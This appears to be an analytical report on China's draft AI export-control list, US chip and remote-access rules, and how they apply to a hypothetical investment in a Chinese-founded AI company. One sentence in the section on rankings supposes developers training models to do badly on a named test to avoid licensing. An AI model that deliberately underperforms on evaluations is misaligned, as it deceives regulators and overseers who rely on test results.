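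Only the ranking test adjusts automatically as models improve. Greenberg Traurig notes that the ranking is judged at the time of export, so a model that was ninth in the world in January might need no licence in June if enough better models had overtaken it. The parameter and compute thresholds are fixed. In September, Alibaba announced plans for models with five to ten trillion parameters, and if its rivals follow, two trillion will soon be an ordinary size. The ministry promises to remove outdated technology from the catalogue, but this will have to be done manually.

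The entry covers a model's weights, key checkpoints (copies saved partway through training), source code, architecture design, and methods for making training and use more efficient. A company might therefore need a licence to send training software to a foreign partner, even if the model stayed in Hangzhou.

### Which rankings count?

Lawyers and analysts have criticised the rank test most. The draft refers to public evaluations by "mainstream" testing organisations and large industrial platforms, in China or abroad, but names none of them. The rankings can cover overall performance, specialised abilities, worldwide usage, safety, training efficiency and "others". ChinaTalk notes that rankings often differ, and that one top-ten place on one narrow measure might be enough to meet the test.

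Some of these measures have little to do with how powerful a model is. A cheap model that millions of people use for simple chores could rank in the top ten for usage, and a small model could rank there for training efficiency because it took so little computation to train. Larkfield's hospital model would be nowhere near the top ten overall, but it might come third if a respected testing body published a table of medical summarisers. Larkfield would then legally have frontier technology, and it might learn this from a ranking it had not entered.

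Some vagueness can be justified. If the ministries named a single test, developers could train their models to do badly on it or decline to take part. Officials would also have to rewrite the catalogue whenever the test became too easy. But exporters have to decide for themselves whether the rules apply to them, and they cannot do this reliably with an open-ended list of rankings. A short published list that the ministries could revise every few months would keep most of the flexibility.

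A smaller problem is how to count a sparse model's parameters, though the choice could change the result completely. ChinaTalk and 荣 both use the total. If officials counted only active parameters, as the European Commission does when it estimates compute, Qwen3.8-2.4T-A95B would be treated as a 95-billion-parameter model, at about a twentieth of the threshold. The ministries almost certainly mean the total, since otherwise the test would catch hardly any Chinese model, but they could confirm this in a few words in the final text.

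The official reply to worries about scope is that the controls are "precise and limited". The ministry says that most of the listed technologies have specific technical indicators, that most AI technology will remain free to export, and that companies with problems can consult the two ministries. *China's proposed AI export controls target top-ranked foundation models, advanced agents* (DIGITIMES, 2026) similarly expects companies to face more clearly defined restrictions than before. That is fair for the parameter count, but it doesn't answer the complaint about rankings, because nobody has specified what the indicator's number, ten, refers to.

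### Agents, measured by steps and tools

The draft measures what an agent does, so its agent entries could cover a product like Manus, which ran on other companies' models and would meet none of the three tests for large models. 荣 gives the thresholds for three technologies, and again meeting any one of them is enough.

| Technology | Size | Performance |
|---|---|---|
| Planning | Splits a job into a chain of at least 20 sub-tasks | At least 80% accuracy in splitting the job; at least 90% success on sub-tasks |
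| Teamwork | At least 60 agents working at once | Takes no more than twice as long as a single agent; at least 85% consistency |
| Tool use | At least 200 outside tools | At least 90% accuracy in choosing a tool; at least 90% success when combining more than a few |

A second group of agent technologies must meet several conditions together, and one of them is again a depth of 20 steps.

Some of these figures are less demanding than they look. Suppose an agent succeeds at each sub-task 90% of the time, each attempt is independent and it never corrects a mistake. Its chance of completing all 20 is 0.9²⁰, or about 12%. An agent that failed seven long jobs out of eight could therefore meet that part of the planning test. Real agents do fix errors, so the true figure might be much higher, but a success rate for single steps is still a poor guide to whether the agent finishes the job.

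The rates also depend on the task. An agent might complete 95% of the steps in booking a trip but 50% of those in repairing a large program, so a company that wanted to avoid a licence could test its agent on the repair. Regulators would need to agree on a set of tasks for different testers to get the same results, whereas anyone with a model's file can check its parameter count.

Even so, capability thresholds are unusual in an export law. The Chinese agent entries apply to what a finished system can do, including one that a small company has assembled from other people's parts, whereas the American outbound rule and the California and New York statutes start from the amount of computation used to build a model.

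### Models that inherit the status of their data

Two entries depend on a model's training data. A model trained on core data would be banned from export, and one trained on important data, the less sensitive grade, would need an export licence.

Jincheng Tongda & Neal describes two exceptions for important data. One applies if the public can lawfully obtain the data. The other applies only if important data make up no more than 0.1% of the training data. The company must also show that the data did not substantially improve the model's ability to develop core technology in the field concerned, that the company took the necessary security measures, and that the model does not reproduce the data in its answers.

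If the ministries measured the share in tokens, a model like DeepSeek-V3, which trained on 14.8 trillion tokens, could include almost 15 billion tokens of important data before reaching the 0.1 per cent threshold. At 1,000 tokens each, that would be nearly 15 million hospital records. For a small developer, the result would depend on whether the ministries counted only the developer's own training data or also the data used to train the model it started from. If Larkfield fine-tuned Alibaba's Qwen on records that regulators had classed as important, those records might be nearly all of the data Larkfield used but a tiny part of all the data used to train the finished model.

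The condition about improving core technology most clearly turns a data rule into a capability rule. Under the draft, officials would ask whether the records had made the model better at something that matters to the state, as well as whether it could repeat them. A rule meant only to prevent leaks would need just the second test. The exceptions apply only to the entry on data. A model with two trillion parameters would still need a licence, whether its share of important data was 0.1% or zero.

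For core data there is no minimum share and no easier procedure. The ministry has said that foreign customers may use restricted models through an API, but its assurance does not address prohibited models. A developer that trained a model on core data therefore cannot safely assume that it can sell access abroad.

### The duty already in force

None of these bans or licences applies yet, but companies must already register each export of the 40 listed technologies in the commerce ministry's online system before it takes place, according to the announcement reproduced in 华尔街见闻's *两部门：拟禁止、限制出口人工智能、生物医药、光伏三个领域40项技术* (2026).

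Four events require registration:

- a transfer of ownership of the technology abroad, such as a sale of intellectual property;
- permission for someone abroad to use technology that is in China, such as a licence to run a model's weights;
- a change that makes a foreign person the owner or actual controller of technology in China;
- anything else the ministry specifies later.

The third event links capability to investment, because a takeover creates a duty to register only if the technology meets the thresholds. If an American company bought all of Moonshot, the parties would have to register the change because Kimi K3 has more than two trillion parameters. They would not have to register the purchase of a Chinese developer whose technology met none of the draft's criteria. The foreign investment security review that officials used against Meta would apply in both cases because it has no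 capability test, and a buyer could pass one procedure but fail the other.

Most venture investments would not count. Greenberg Traurig says a minority stake that changes neither the owner nor the actual controller is not a trigger by itself, although the rights attached to it might be. A foreign company that bought a fifth of a Chinese Larkfield with ordinary votes would probably have nothing to register. That would be much less clear if it also got a veto over the budget and the right to choose the head of research. In Chinese company law, an actual controller is someone who can direct a company's conduct in practice, but the announcement does not adopt that definition.

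It also does not address variable interest entities, the structure through which many Chinese technology companies have raised foreign money. Investors buy shares in an offshore company, which controls the Chinese business through contracts because Chinese law restricts direct foreign ownership. If the offshore company was already the actual controller, it is unclear whether selling that company to Meta changes anything inside China.

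The third trigger may close the route that Manus took, as ChinaTalk argues, but the rule would usually apply earlier, when a start-up moves to Singapore. The start-up normally transfers its intellectual property to the new company, which is the first event on the list, so officials would hear about the move before there was an American buyer. The third trigger fits a later sale rather badly if the start-up finished moving years ago and its technology is no longer in China.

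ChinaTalk also expects such takeovers to need a licence once the catalogue is final. If they do, a developer with a model trained on core data could not get one, because the technology is prohibited. That would in effect bar a foreign takeover of the company unless it first disposed of the model. But the ministries have listed changes of control only as events to register, and have not yet confirmed that they will treat each one as an export.

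Registering an export does not authorize it, and Jincheng Tongda & Neal stresses that registration is separate from licensing. The ministry says it wants to learn how much demand there is for these exports and to guard against risks in the meantime. According to ChinaTalk, no earlier revision of the catalogue came with a temporary register. The form has fields for the recipient, the user, the purpose and the secrecy grade. It also has a field for exports made without a contract, which may be meant for open-source releases or code shared within a group.

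On 22 October, the CCTV-linked account Yuyuan Tantian said that two large developers, DeepSeek and its rival MiniMax, had registered and then completed open-source releases and overseas licensing, according to IT之家's *DeepSeek、MiniMax 已顺利履行登记手续，完成开源和海外授权使用*. The process took six days, which is fast for any licensing office. But state media had every reason to publicise two easy cases, and neither involved a foreign buyer taking over a company.

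### Selling answers and handing over weights

The ministry asks whether restricted technology leaves China, so the same model can require a licence when sold in one form but not in another. The table shows this for a model in the restricted class.

| What the developer does | Proposed treatment |
|---|---|
| Serves foreign customers from China through an API, app or website | Not a technology export |
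| Puts a "lightweight" version on customers' phones or computers | Not a technology export |
| Runs the model on its own cloud abroad | Export; automatic licence may be available |
| Installs the model on a foreign customer's servers | Export; ordinary licence |
| Publishes the weights for the first time | Export; automatic licence |
| Shares restricted technology in joint research that uses foreign resources | Export; automatic licence |
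| Supplies weights that are already public | Outside the controls |

A transfer abroad counts as an export even if the Chinese company keeps the intellectual property. Jincheng Tongda & Neal explains that a customer who runs the weights under a licence has obtained the use of the technology. For the same reason, a developer that moves its model to its own data centre in Frankfurt has exported it, even though it has not given the model to anyone else.

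Calling the product a service doesn't help either. If a Chinese Larkfield served its German hospitals through an API but ran the model in Frankfurt to keep patient records in Europe, the hospitals would receive only summaries, but the weights would still have left China. European data law pushes the company towards servers in Europe, although Chinese export law makes it simpler to keep them in China. An automatic licence would resolve this conflict for Larkfield's own machines. The outcome is less certain for machines rented from Amazon, because the ministry mentions a company's "own" cloud and similar cases in which the risk is fairly controllable.

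"Lightweight" has no definition so far. A compressed or distilled model may keep much of the original's ability at a particular task. If officials read the word generously, a company could ship a very capable model to every laptop in Europe without a licence, while a strict reading might require a licence for ordinary phone software.

Distinguishing between service and transfer makes sense if the aim is to keep control of the model file. It protects the model's capability less well, because foreign competitors could use the API to distil the model. The developer can forbid distillation in its terms, but the export rules would not stop it.

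The rules treat open source most generously. The ministry promises to issue automatic licences almost as soon as a company files for them, and the rules don't cover technology that is already public. Greenberg Traurig points out that these are two different exemptions. A model that its developer is about to publish is not yet public, so the first release of a restricted model would still need the automatic licence. According to ChinaTalk, this treatment gives laboratories an incentive to publish their largest models before the final list takes effect.

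Publishing the weights also lifts restrictions only on what the developer has published. Anyone may download Kimi K3, but whatever Moonshot used to make the model and has not released would remain restricted. A laboratory's training code and unfinished checkpoints can be worth more to a competitor than the finished model. Baidu has kept the weights of ERNIE 5.0 private, so it would need a licence to install the model for a single foreign bank, though it could apparently publish the same weights worldwide with an automatic licence.

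That result makes more sense as industrial policy than as safety policy. Chinese developers have gained users and a reputation abroad by releasing free models, while a private sale of weights gives one foreign company an advantage. A government can also use discretionary licences to grant favours. The ministry, for instance, offers extra help with exports to members of the World AI Cooperation Organization, an international body that China promotes, when they need the technology to build up their own AI.

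### Is the list final?

The ministry presents the changes as routine, saying that it has revised the catalogue regularly since 2001 and is not targeting any country. Experts quoted in Global Times' *China adds 40 technologies in AI, biomedicine and PV for export controls* (2026) say China needs to update the list because it used mainly to import technology and now exports it too. Ryan Etzcorn of the consultancy Ankura China Advisors told The Straits Times that the revision was "more than routine maintenance", because the draft concentrates on industries in which China has a growing lead.

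Etzcorn's argument is stronger on AI. A routine update would hardly need an emergency register, and the draft replaces an almost empty part of the catalogue with 23 entries. The claim that China is closing its AI industry is less convincing, because the API exemption and the automatic licences leave most of what Chinese developers now do abroad untouched. The developers with the most to lose are those that keep their best models private and want foreign owners.

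The ministries had not adopted the list by 20 November, when Akin wrote that the technologies and activities companies must register were still unsettled. The previous additions, on battery materials, took about six months from draft to final list, from January to July 2025. The United States is moving in the opposite direction on thresholds and has a legal deadline in March 2027 for its outbound investment rules, but the Chinese ministries have set no date. Until they finish, exporters have to register technology under thresholds that may still change.

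## Do limits on chips and computing power regulate transactions or capabilities?

China's draft list covers technology that a developer has already built. The United States also restricts what foreign developers need to build it, especially advanced chips. An American chip licence permits a particular sale or other transfer, but the purpose of requiring one is to limit what the buyer, or anyone who rents the buyer's chips, can build.

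In January 2026, the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security, which controls dual-use exports, began reviewing sales of Nvidia's H200 and similar chips to China case by case. According to the bureau's *News and Updates* (2026), the seller must show that the sale will not reduce the chip production available to American customers, that the buyer screens its own customers, and that an independent American laboratory has tested the chips. The text in the Federal Register (2026) also requires a list of remote users in China, Macau and six other countries. These conditions give officials information about who will use the chips but do not limit the size of the model the buyer may train.

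American rules measure chips by total processing performance (TPP), which is roughly a chip's top speed, in trillions of operations a second, multiplied by the bit length of the numbers it works with. Nvidia's H100 can do about 989 trillion operations a second on 16-bit numbers, so its TPP is about 15,800. The law firm AnJie Broad warns in *BIS海外云算力限制的适用范围与边界* (2026) that companies need proper technical data to classify a chip and should not rely on advertised speeds, so conversions into H100s are approximate.

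### The AI Diffusion Rule

In January 2025, a week before President Biden left office, the bureau published the *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion*, usually called the AI Diffusion Rule. It required a licence to send advanced chips anywhere in the world, with exceptions that depended mainly on the country. Mondaq's *US Department Of Commerce Issues Interim Final Rule* (2025) describes three groups of countries.

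| Destination | Treatment of advanced chips |
|---|---|
| 18 allies | No limit on quantity, unless the buyer or its ultimate parent had its headquarters in an arms-embargoed country or Macau |
| 23 arms-embargoed countries, including China, and Macau | Officials would presume to refuse a licence |
| All other countries | Licence or exception needed, with a default allocation of 790 million TPP per country |

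The default allocation was equivalent to about 50,000 H100s, and a country could get up to twice as much by giving Washington satisfactory security commitments. At 40% of their top speed, 50,000 H100s would take about two months to perform 10²⁶ operations. A country could therefore have hosted a frontier project within its allocation if nobody else there needed many chips.

Other limits applied to companies. A single buyer could receive up to 26.9 million TPP a year (about 1,700 H100s) without a licence, according to Mondaq's *Commerce Department Publishes Artificial Intelligence "Diffusion" Rulemaking* (2025). Large cloud companies could get one authorisation to build data centres in most of the world, provided they kept at least 75% of their controlled chips in the United States and allied countries and no more than 7% in any one country outside that group.

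The Diffusion Rule also put the unpublished weights of models trained with 10²⁶ or more operations under export control. Officials would refuse licences by default, except for exports to the same 18 allies. According to Wiley Rein's *BIS Announces New Regulatory Framework For AI* (2025), the control extended to models trained abroad in data centres that used controlled American chips. This part of the rule had a true capability threshold, but it applied only when somebody exported the weights.

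Companies had until 15 May 2025 to comply with most of the rule. The bureau abandoned it that month after protests from industry and allied governments.

### Renting what you cannot buy

By then, Chinese developers could also get computing power by renting it abroad. The United States had restricted sales of advanced chips to China since October 2022, and an October 2023 rule also barred exporters from sending chips to other countries "for an entity" headquartered in China. But that rule did not expressly cover a data centre that kept the chips and rented out time on them. According to National Law Review's *BIS Buys a New Toaster* (2026), Malaysia, Singapore, Indonesia and Thailand suddenly became some of the largest importers of AI chips, partly to serve customers in China.

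The bureau's advice had encouraged this reading of the law. WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026) quotes earlier guidance that a cloud provider "is not shipping or transmitting any commodity, software, or technology to the user", which would mean there was no export to license.

In May 2025, the bureau warned that training models for Chinese companies could be a sign of prohibited military-intelligence or weapons work, and that foreign companies that did such training could be put on a trade blacklist (Mondaq's *BIS Rescinds Its AI Diffusion Rule And Issues Compliance Guidance* (2025)). The warning did not cover ordinary commercial training.

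### The rule of November 2026

The new rule took effect on 19 November 2026. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026) says the aim is to stop companies based in "countries of concern" from training advanced models on American chips in other countries. The bureau's announcement says, unusually, that the Treasury and the National Security Council wrote the rule and directed its release. WilmerHale takes this as a sign that officials disagreed about whether to issue it.

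The rule requires a licence to send covered chips to any data centre that the supplier knows will provide more than 12 million TPP, about 760 H100s, to companies that are headquartered, or whose ultimate parent is headquartered, in China, Macau or another country under an American arms embargo. Data centres that share work over a network count as one. Jones Day's *United States Imposes License Requirements On Remote Access To Significant Computing Power* (2026) notes that "knowledge" includes awareness of a high probability that this will happen, so a supplier cannot ignore clear signs that a data centre will serve such a company. If the data centre's operator will not identify its customers, the supplier must resolve the doubt before shipping.

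US law can apply to a data centre in Malaysia because the chips there remain subject to US export rules after their first sale, even if a Taiwanese factory made them. Several parties can therefore be responsible for getting a licence.

| Situation | Who needs a licence |
|---|---|
| A supplier sends chips to a data centre that it knows serves Chinese companies above the threshold | The supplier, before shipping |
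| A data centre starts to provide such a service with chips it already has | Its owner or operator, or whoever else makes the transfer |
| A data centre was already providing such a service before the rule | The data centre, by 17 February 2027 |
| Anyone sends covered chips to or within Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand or Brazil | The sender, unless the recipient or its ultimate parent has its headquarters in the United States and the sender files monthly reports |

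In guidance issued on 1 December, the bureau confirmed the February deadline for existing services and said that officials would review requests case by case, according to the American state-funded broadcaster VOA. AnJie Broad stresses that an operator must have the licence by that deadline, not just a pending application. An operator that continues without a licence could face fines, lose its supply of chips or end up on the trade blacklist.

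One exclusion depends on what the computing power is used for. Companies that file the required paperwork may rent computing power above the threshold for commercial recommender systems, which choose the products or videos a customer sees. ByteDance could apparently rent thousands of chips abroad to select videos, but not to train a chatbot.

The headquarters test is also narrower than the look-through review China applied to Manus. AnJie Broad notes that Chinese founders, employees or minority shareholders do not by themselves bring a customer under the rule. A start-up that had really moved its headquarters and parent company to Singapore could rent as many chips as it liked, as long as it did not use them on behalf of a company in China.

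### What can 760 chips build?

At 40% of their top speed, 760 H100s would take about four months to perform the 3.3 × 10²⁴ operations used to train DeepSeek-V3, a little over a year to reach 10²⁵, and more than ten years to reach 10²⁶. The threshold therefore allows someone to train a model on the scale of DeepSeek-V3 but makes it hard to train one of the largest models in a useful time.

TPP measures how fast a group of chips can work, whereas training compute measures how much work they did. A customer can stay below the limit and rent for longer, or buy time from several providers whose data centres are not linked. A Chinese carmaker that rents 1,000 H100s to simulate crashes would trigger the rule, although it is not building a general-purpose model. The licence requirement covers computing power for running models as well as for training them.

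The text is also somewhat unclear about whose use counts. Suppose a Chinese Larkfield rents 500 H100s in a Malaysian data centre, which is about 7.9 million TPP, and another Chinese company rents 500 more in the same building. Each is below the 12 million limit, but their combined total is about 15.8 million. AnJie Broad finds it unclear whether officials will count each customer separately or add them up. If they add them up, Larkfield's access could depend on how much an unrelated company rents.

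The rule is closer to regulating capability than an ordinary chip licence is, because it continues to cover the computing power after the sale and measures how much a customer gets. But a transfer or change of use still triggers it, whether it applies depends on where the customer is headquartered, and nobody has to measure the model.

### Foreign owners of data centres

Suppose a Singaporean fund owns a data centre in Malaysia with 2,000 H100s, rents them all to a Chinese laboratory, and has borrowed against the rent. Unless the fund gets a licence by 17 February, it has to cut the laboratory's access to below the threshold or find another customer. Dechert's *New AI Export Controls* (2026) warns lenders that licensing problems can reduce both an owner's revenue and the value of its collateral, making loans harder to repay or refinance. The fund might also need a licence to sell the chips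 to another Malaysian company, so a lender that seized them could not easily sell them.

Switching to Chinese chips would be risky too. In its May 2025 guidance, the bureau said that using Huawei's Ascend chips "risks violating" American export rules, and told companies to check with the supplier that the chips had the necessary authorisations.

An American company with a data centre next door could receive new chips without a licence for Malaysia, provided the supplier filed its monthly reports. It would still need a licence to serve Chinese customers above the threshold. If the company sold its business to the Singaporean fund, future shipments would need the Malaysia licence. Foreign ownership therefore affects whether a data centre in these five countries needs a licence for new chips, even if it has no Chinese customers.

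The United Arab Emirates obtained better terms by agreement. In July 2026, the bureau allowed the Emirati government and certain companies to receive advanced chips without a licence. The announcement mentioned the country's promise to match its domestic spending on AI infrastructure with investment in the United States. Holland & Knight's *Controls In The Cloud* (2026) describes the arrangement as a licence requirement with an exception for preapproved companies. In this case, access to chips depends partly on a foreign state's willingness to invest.

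Owners also face legal risk over what they did before November. The bureau maintains that the 2023 rule already prohibited sending chips to third countries to provide computing power to Chinese companies. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) calls the bureau's statements about earlier deployments "significant but contestable". In guidance of 31 May, the Bureau of Industry and Security (2026) had told genuine data-centre operators that they did not have to stop their ongoing activities if they otherwise followed the rules. A new licence would let an owner continue but might not prevent a penalty for past service.

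It is also unclear whether the bureau has this power. Congress let it regulate exports of goods, software and technology, and a customer who rents a chip receives none of them. The bureau had supported the Remote Access Security Act, a bill that would extend its authority to remote access. WilmerHale points out that this support suggests the bureau thought it needed a new law. The bureau's best answer is probably that it is licensing what happens to the chip, including a change in its use, and not the rental itself. That argument is stronger when a supplier ships new chips than when an owner abroad signs a new customer.

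### Access to the models

The November rule adds no new licence requirement for American models. It formally removed the Diffusion Rule's control on unpublished weights, as National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026) explains. The bureau had never enforced that control, so the repeal changed little in practice. An American developer could now send the weights of a model trained with 10²⁷ operations to Malaysia without a licence under that control, though a Malaysian company would need a licence to import the chips to run the model. Sanctions and military-user controls could still apply to the weights.

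The administration can also limit foreign access by blocking a model's release, and the policy group ARI says it does so using unpublished criteria. Unlike an export control, a blocked release denies access to Americans as well as foreigners.

The chip rule may limit some access indirectly. Jones Day reads it as requiring a licence when a customer uses remote computing power to train or supply models for companies in China and the other listed countries. If a Singaporean business ran a model on a large rented cluster for clients in Shanghai, the data centre might therefore need a licence. The size of the cluster would matter, but not how capable the model was.

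These controls do little to prevent distillation, because a developer that trains its model on a stronger model's answers receives text, not chips or weights. Even if the government had enforced the Diffusion Rule, its control on weights would not have covered text from an API.

American companies have been trying to stop distillation themselves. VOA reports that in September 2026 Anthropic said it had detected and disrupted unauthorised distillation by several Chinese developers, including Zhipu and Moonshot. OpenAI said it had stopped an effort to extract its models' protected reasoning, which users do not normally see, and linked part of the activity to people associated with Moonshot. Moonshot denies that its Kimi K3 model improved through distillation and credits changes to its architecture.

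The accusations come from competitors, and only they have full records of how customers used their models. If the accusations are right, distillation lets a laboratory with few chips gain some of the capability that the chip controls are meant to deny it. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution told VOA that measures against distillation are likely to affect some Chinese laboratories sooner than the chip rule will, because intermediate releases depend on post-training. Limits on rented computing power matter more for the large initial training runs behind a new flagship model.

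### Zhipu, Moonshot and Huawei's chips

On 26 November, Reuters cited people familiar with the matter as saying that Zhipu's GLM-5.5, due that month, was behind schedule. One of them said the new restrictions could delay it until early 2027 or beyond. VOA reported an estimate from someone who knows Moonshot's operations that the gap between the company's major releases could grow from about six months to more than a year if it lost all access to computing power abroad.

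The evidence so far is thin. Reuters reported Zhipu's delay a week after the rule took effect, when existing services still had almost three months to obtain licences, so the rule probably did not cause the initial delay. The estimate for Moonshot assumes a complete loss of access, which licences or smaller rentals might prevent. Both companies' sources are anonymous and may have reasons to exaggerate the harm or to blame Washington for the companies' own problems.

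The effect should also vary between developers. Paul Triolo of the consultancy DGA-Albright Stonebridge Group told VOA that Moonshot and Alibaba rely more heavily on foreign data centres with advanced Nvidia chips, while others combine Nvidia and Chinese hardware. Zhipu and DeepSeek have been working with Huawei to build systems around its Ascend chips.

Whether Chinese chips can fill the gap depends on their quantity and reliability. Triolo says China's chip industry still struggles to supply enough computing power for training, and calls 2027 "a critical year" for learning whether Huawei's systems can sustain long training runs at close to the performance of leading Western developers. A cluster that often fails partway through a run wastes time and electricity, even if each chip has a high rated speed.

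Chan expects the gap between Chinese models and the best American ones to widen at first, and Chinese laboratories that have already adapted their software to domestic chips to have an advantage. Over time, the change could make the Chinese industry less vulnerable to foreign restrictions. If Chinese developers learn to train frontier models entirely on Huawei chips, there will be no sale or rental for American officials to license.

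## How would one investment fare under each set of rules?

Several of these rules can apply to the same deal and lead to opposite results, as in this invented example. Two Chinese engineers founded a company called Saltmarsh in Hangzhou and later moved its headquarters and parent company to Singapore. They are still Chinese citizens and together own 60% of the shares. A subsidiary in Hangzhou does most of the research, trained Saltmarsh's only large model and keeps the weights, which Saltmarsh has never published. Customers in Europe and California use the model through an API. An American fund now wants to buy new shares amounting to 8% of the company and take a board seat.

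The model has 2.4 trillion parameters, of which 60 billion are active for each token, and it trained on 40 trillion tokens:

6 × (60 × 10⁹) × (40 × 10¹²) ≈ 1.4 × 10²⁵ operations

The model therefore meets the size threshold in China's draft export list (two trillion parameters), but the computation it used is about a seventh of the list's compute threshold. That computation is above the threshold in the EU AI Act (10²⁵) and below the one in California's SB 53 (10²⁶).

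The table also covers three variations. In the first, Saltmarsh doesn't train a model and sells an agent that runs on another company's model. In the second, a Gulf state fund buys the same stake in an American laboratory that has an identical model. In the third, Saltmarsh licenses its weights to an American company and nobody buys shares. Italics mark the answers that differ from those for the original deal.

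| Rule | Original deal | Agent on another firm's model | Gulf fund, American laboratory | Licence of weights, no shares |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| US outbound rule in force | Prohibited | *Allowed without notice, if Saltmarsh leaves the model unmodified and has no other covered work* | *Does not apply* | *Does not apply* |
| US outbound proposal | Prohibited | Prohibited | *Does not apply* | *Probably does not apply* |
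| CFIUS | Does not apply | Does not apply | *Can review, if the laboratory is a TID business* | Does not apply |
| China's security review | Probably no filing | Probably no filing | Does not apply | Probably no filing |
| China's registration duty, in force | Not for the share purchase | Not for the share purchase | Does not apply | *Register before the transfer* |
| China's draft export list | No licence for the share purchase | No licence for the share purchase | Does not apply | *Licence needed* |
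| EU AI Act | Systemic-risk duties | *No duties as a model provider* | Systemic-risk duties | Systemic-risk duties |
| California SB 53 | No duties | No duties | No duties | No duties |

### The American fund and Saltmarsh

Under the current rule, Saltmarsh counts as Chinese by the U.S. Treasury Department's definitions despite its move to Singapore, because Chinese citizens would still own at least half of it (about 55%) after the fund bought its new shares. The fund may not invest, because the model took more than 10²⁵ operations to train and the rule sets no minimum size for a direct purchase of private shares.

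Whether the fund is barred from investing or only has to notify Treasury depends on how much compute Saltmarsh used to train the model. If Saltmarsh had trained the same model on 27 trillion tokens, the total would have been about 9.7 × 10²⁴ operations, and the fund could have invested as long as it notified Treasury. Only Saltmarsh knows the actual total. An outsider who estimated it from test scores, and was too low by the typical factor of 2.2, would get about 6.5 × 10²⁴ and wrongly conclude that the fund only had to notify Treasury.

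Ownership can also be hard to determine. If the founders held 54%, the fund's new shares would dilute them to 49.7%. The ban depends on what the fund knows "at the time of the acquisition", and the definitions don't specify whether to count the shares before or after the dilution. Counting them before is safer. The founders' immigration status also matters, because a Chinese citizen who is a permanent resident of the United States is not a Chinese person under the rule.

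Even then, the rule might cover Saltmarsh. The test for holding companies counts spending as well as revenue and profit, and since Hangzhou does most of the research, it could easily account for more than half of the operating expenses. A company's board can also bring it under the rule. The U.S. Treasury Department's *Outbound Investment Security Program Frequently Asked Questions* (2024) gives the example of a company with no office in China that is covered, whoever owns its shares, because six of its ten directors are Chinese citizens.

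The American proposal would bar the fund from investing, however little computation the model took. Reducing the founders' stake would be less likely to help, because they might still control the company by contract. Saltmarsh could also fall under the ban because of where its main business is located. It has managers in Singapore, researchers in Hangzhou and customers elsewhere. Deciding whether research is its main business takes judgement, but for an AI laboratory it probably is.

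China's security review depends on whether the investor gains control. An 8% stake with one board seat would not normally give the fund control, so it probably has nothing to file unless its contract adds stronger rights. The Hangzhou subsidiary makes it fairly clear that the fund would be investing indirectly in China. If Saltmarsh had closed that office years ago, officials would have to rely on the company's past ties to China, as they may have done with Manus.

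A careful lawyer would still suggest asking first, because officials have reportedly issued private guidance on American money since the Manus case. Only the officials and Saltmarsh would know whether it had received such guidance.

The draft export list would restrict the model's core technology because the model has 2.4 trillion parameters, assuming officials count them all. Either way, the share purchase needs no registration, because it does not make a foreigner the owner or actual controller of technology in China.

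The fund's due diligence is more of a problem. If Hangzhou sends source code or design documents to the fund's engineers so they can check Saltmarsh's claims, it may be giving a foreign company the use of listed technology. Nobody has said whether reading a document counts as use. The commerce ministry's statement on IT之家 leaves exporters to judge whether they need to register.

Saltmarsh also has to consider the technology it shares within its own group. Jincheng Tongda & Neal warns that the rules may affect such sharing, and advises companies to check existing contracts for outstanding deliveries. A new checkpoint sent from Hangzhou to Singapore could need registration even if the American fund withdrew. If the Hangzhou company used its technology to set up a laboratory in Singapore, China's outbound investment provisions would also apply. Zhong Lun's *China's Export Control Landscape in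 the First Half of 2026* (2026) explains that Article 13 of those provisions reinforces the technology export rules in such investments.

The EU AI Act applies because Saltmarsh offers the model in Europe, regardless of the American fund's investment. The model was trained with more than 10²⁵ floating-point operations, which triggers the presumption of systemic risk, so Saltmarsh has to notify the Commission. After that, Saltmarsh could not credibly assure the fund that the model was below the threshold.

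SB 53 places no duties on Saltmarsh. To reach California's threshold, Saltmarsh would have had to train the same model on about 278 trillion tokens, roughly seven times as many as it used.

### An agent on another company's model

Suppose instead that Saltmarsh has not trained a model. Its agent sends requests to another company's model and uses the answers to operate software. Under the current rule, Saltmarsh counts as developing an AI system only if it designs one or substantively modifies the other company's model. If it does neither, and does no other covered work, the fund can buy its 8% stake without notifying Treasury.

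It is difficult to determine what counts as substantive. The U.S. Treasury Department gives removing a model's safeguards as one example. It also exempts fine-tuning strictly for a company's own non-commercial use, except for certain sensitive uses. This suggests that fine-tuning a model for sale could count.

Suppose Saltmarsh fine-tunes an open model that took 2 × 10²⁵ operations to train, and sells the result. The prohibition covers a system "trained using" more than 10²⁵ operations and does not specify who must have done the training. Read literally, it would bar the fund from investing even if Saltmarsh did only a tiny share of the computation. In its guidance, Treasury tells investors to assess each version of a system separately when they consider its intended uses, but gives no matching instruction for compute. The literal reading is therefore possible but far from certain.

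The answer is much clearer in Europe. Under the Commission's one-third guideline, Saltmarsh would generally become a provider of the modified model only if its fine-tuning took more than about 6.7 × 10²⁴ operations. The same fine-tuning could therefore make an investment illegal in the United States but give Saltmarsh no duties as a model provider in Europe. Saltmarsh might still have other duties under the AI Act, depending on what customers used the agent for.

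The American proposal would remove the doubt by prohibiting the investment. The two American rules differ most in this variation. A fund that bought its 8% today could add to it after the new rule took effect only to meet a binding capital commitment made before that date, according to Steptoe's *Treasury Proposes Expanded Outbound Investment Restrictions Under The COINS Act* (2026).

Some investors lend money first and convert the loan into shares later. Under the current rule, the loan and the conversion can be two separate transactions. If the fund lent money to the agent company this year, and the company then trained a model with 1.4 × 10²⁵ operations, the loan could be legal but converting it into shares prohibited.

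Saltmarsh would not be exempt from China's security review just because it trains no model, as the Manus case showed. The draft export list might restrict the agent if it met the planning or tool-use tests. But an investor with an 8% stake and no control would have nothing to register either way.

### A Gulf fund and an American laboratory

If the target is an American laboratory and the investor is a Gulf state fund, CFIUS applies instead of the outbound and Chinese rules. The outcomes under the European and Californian rules stay the same because the model and its customers have not changed.

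An 8% stake is well below the 25% at which a state-owned investor has to file. The board seat would let CFIUS review the deal, but only if the laboratory is a TID business. The size of its model does not make it one, and the model would have been too small even for the repealed export control on weights.

Whether CFIUS can review the stake may depend on the laboratory's data. If the laboratory runs a popular chatbot, more than a million people have probably told the chatbot about their health, and CFIUS could well treat those conversations as sensitive personal data. A laboratory with the same model that sold only programming tools to a few hundred companies might hold no such data, and CFIUS could not review the stake unless the laboratory had other sensitive technology or infrastructure.

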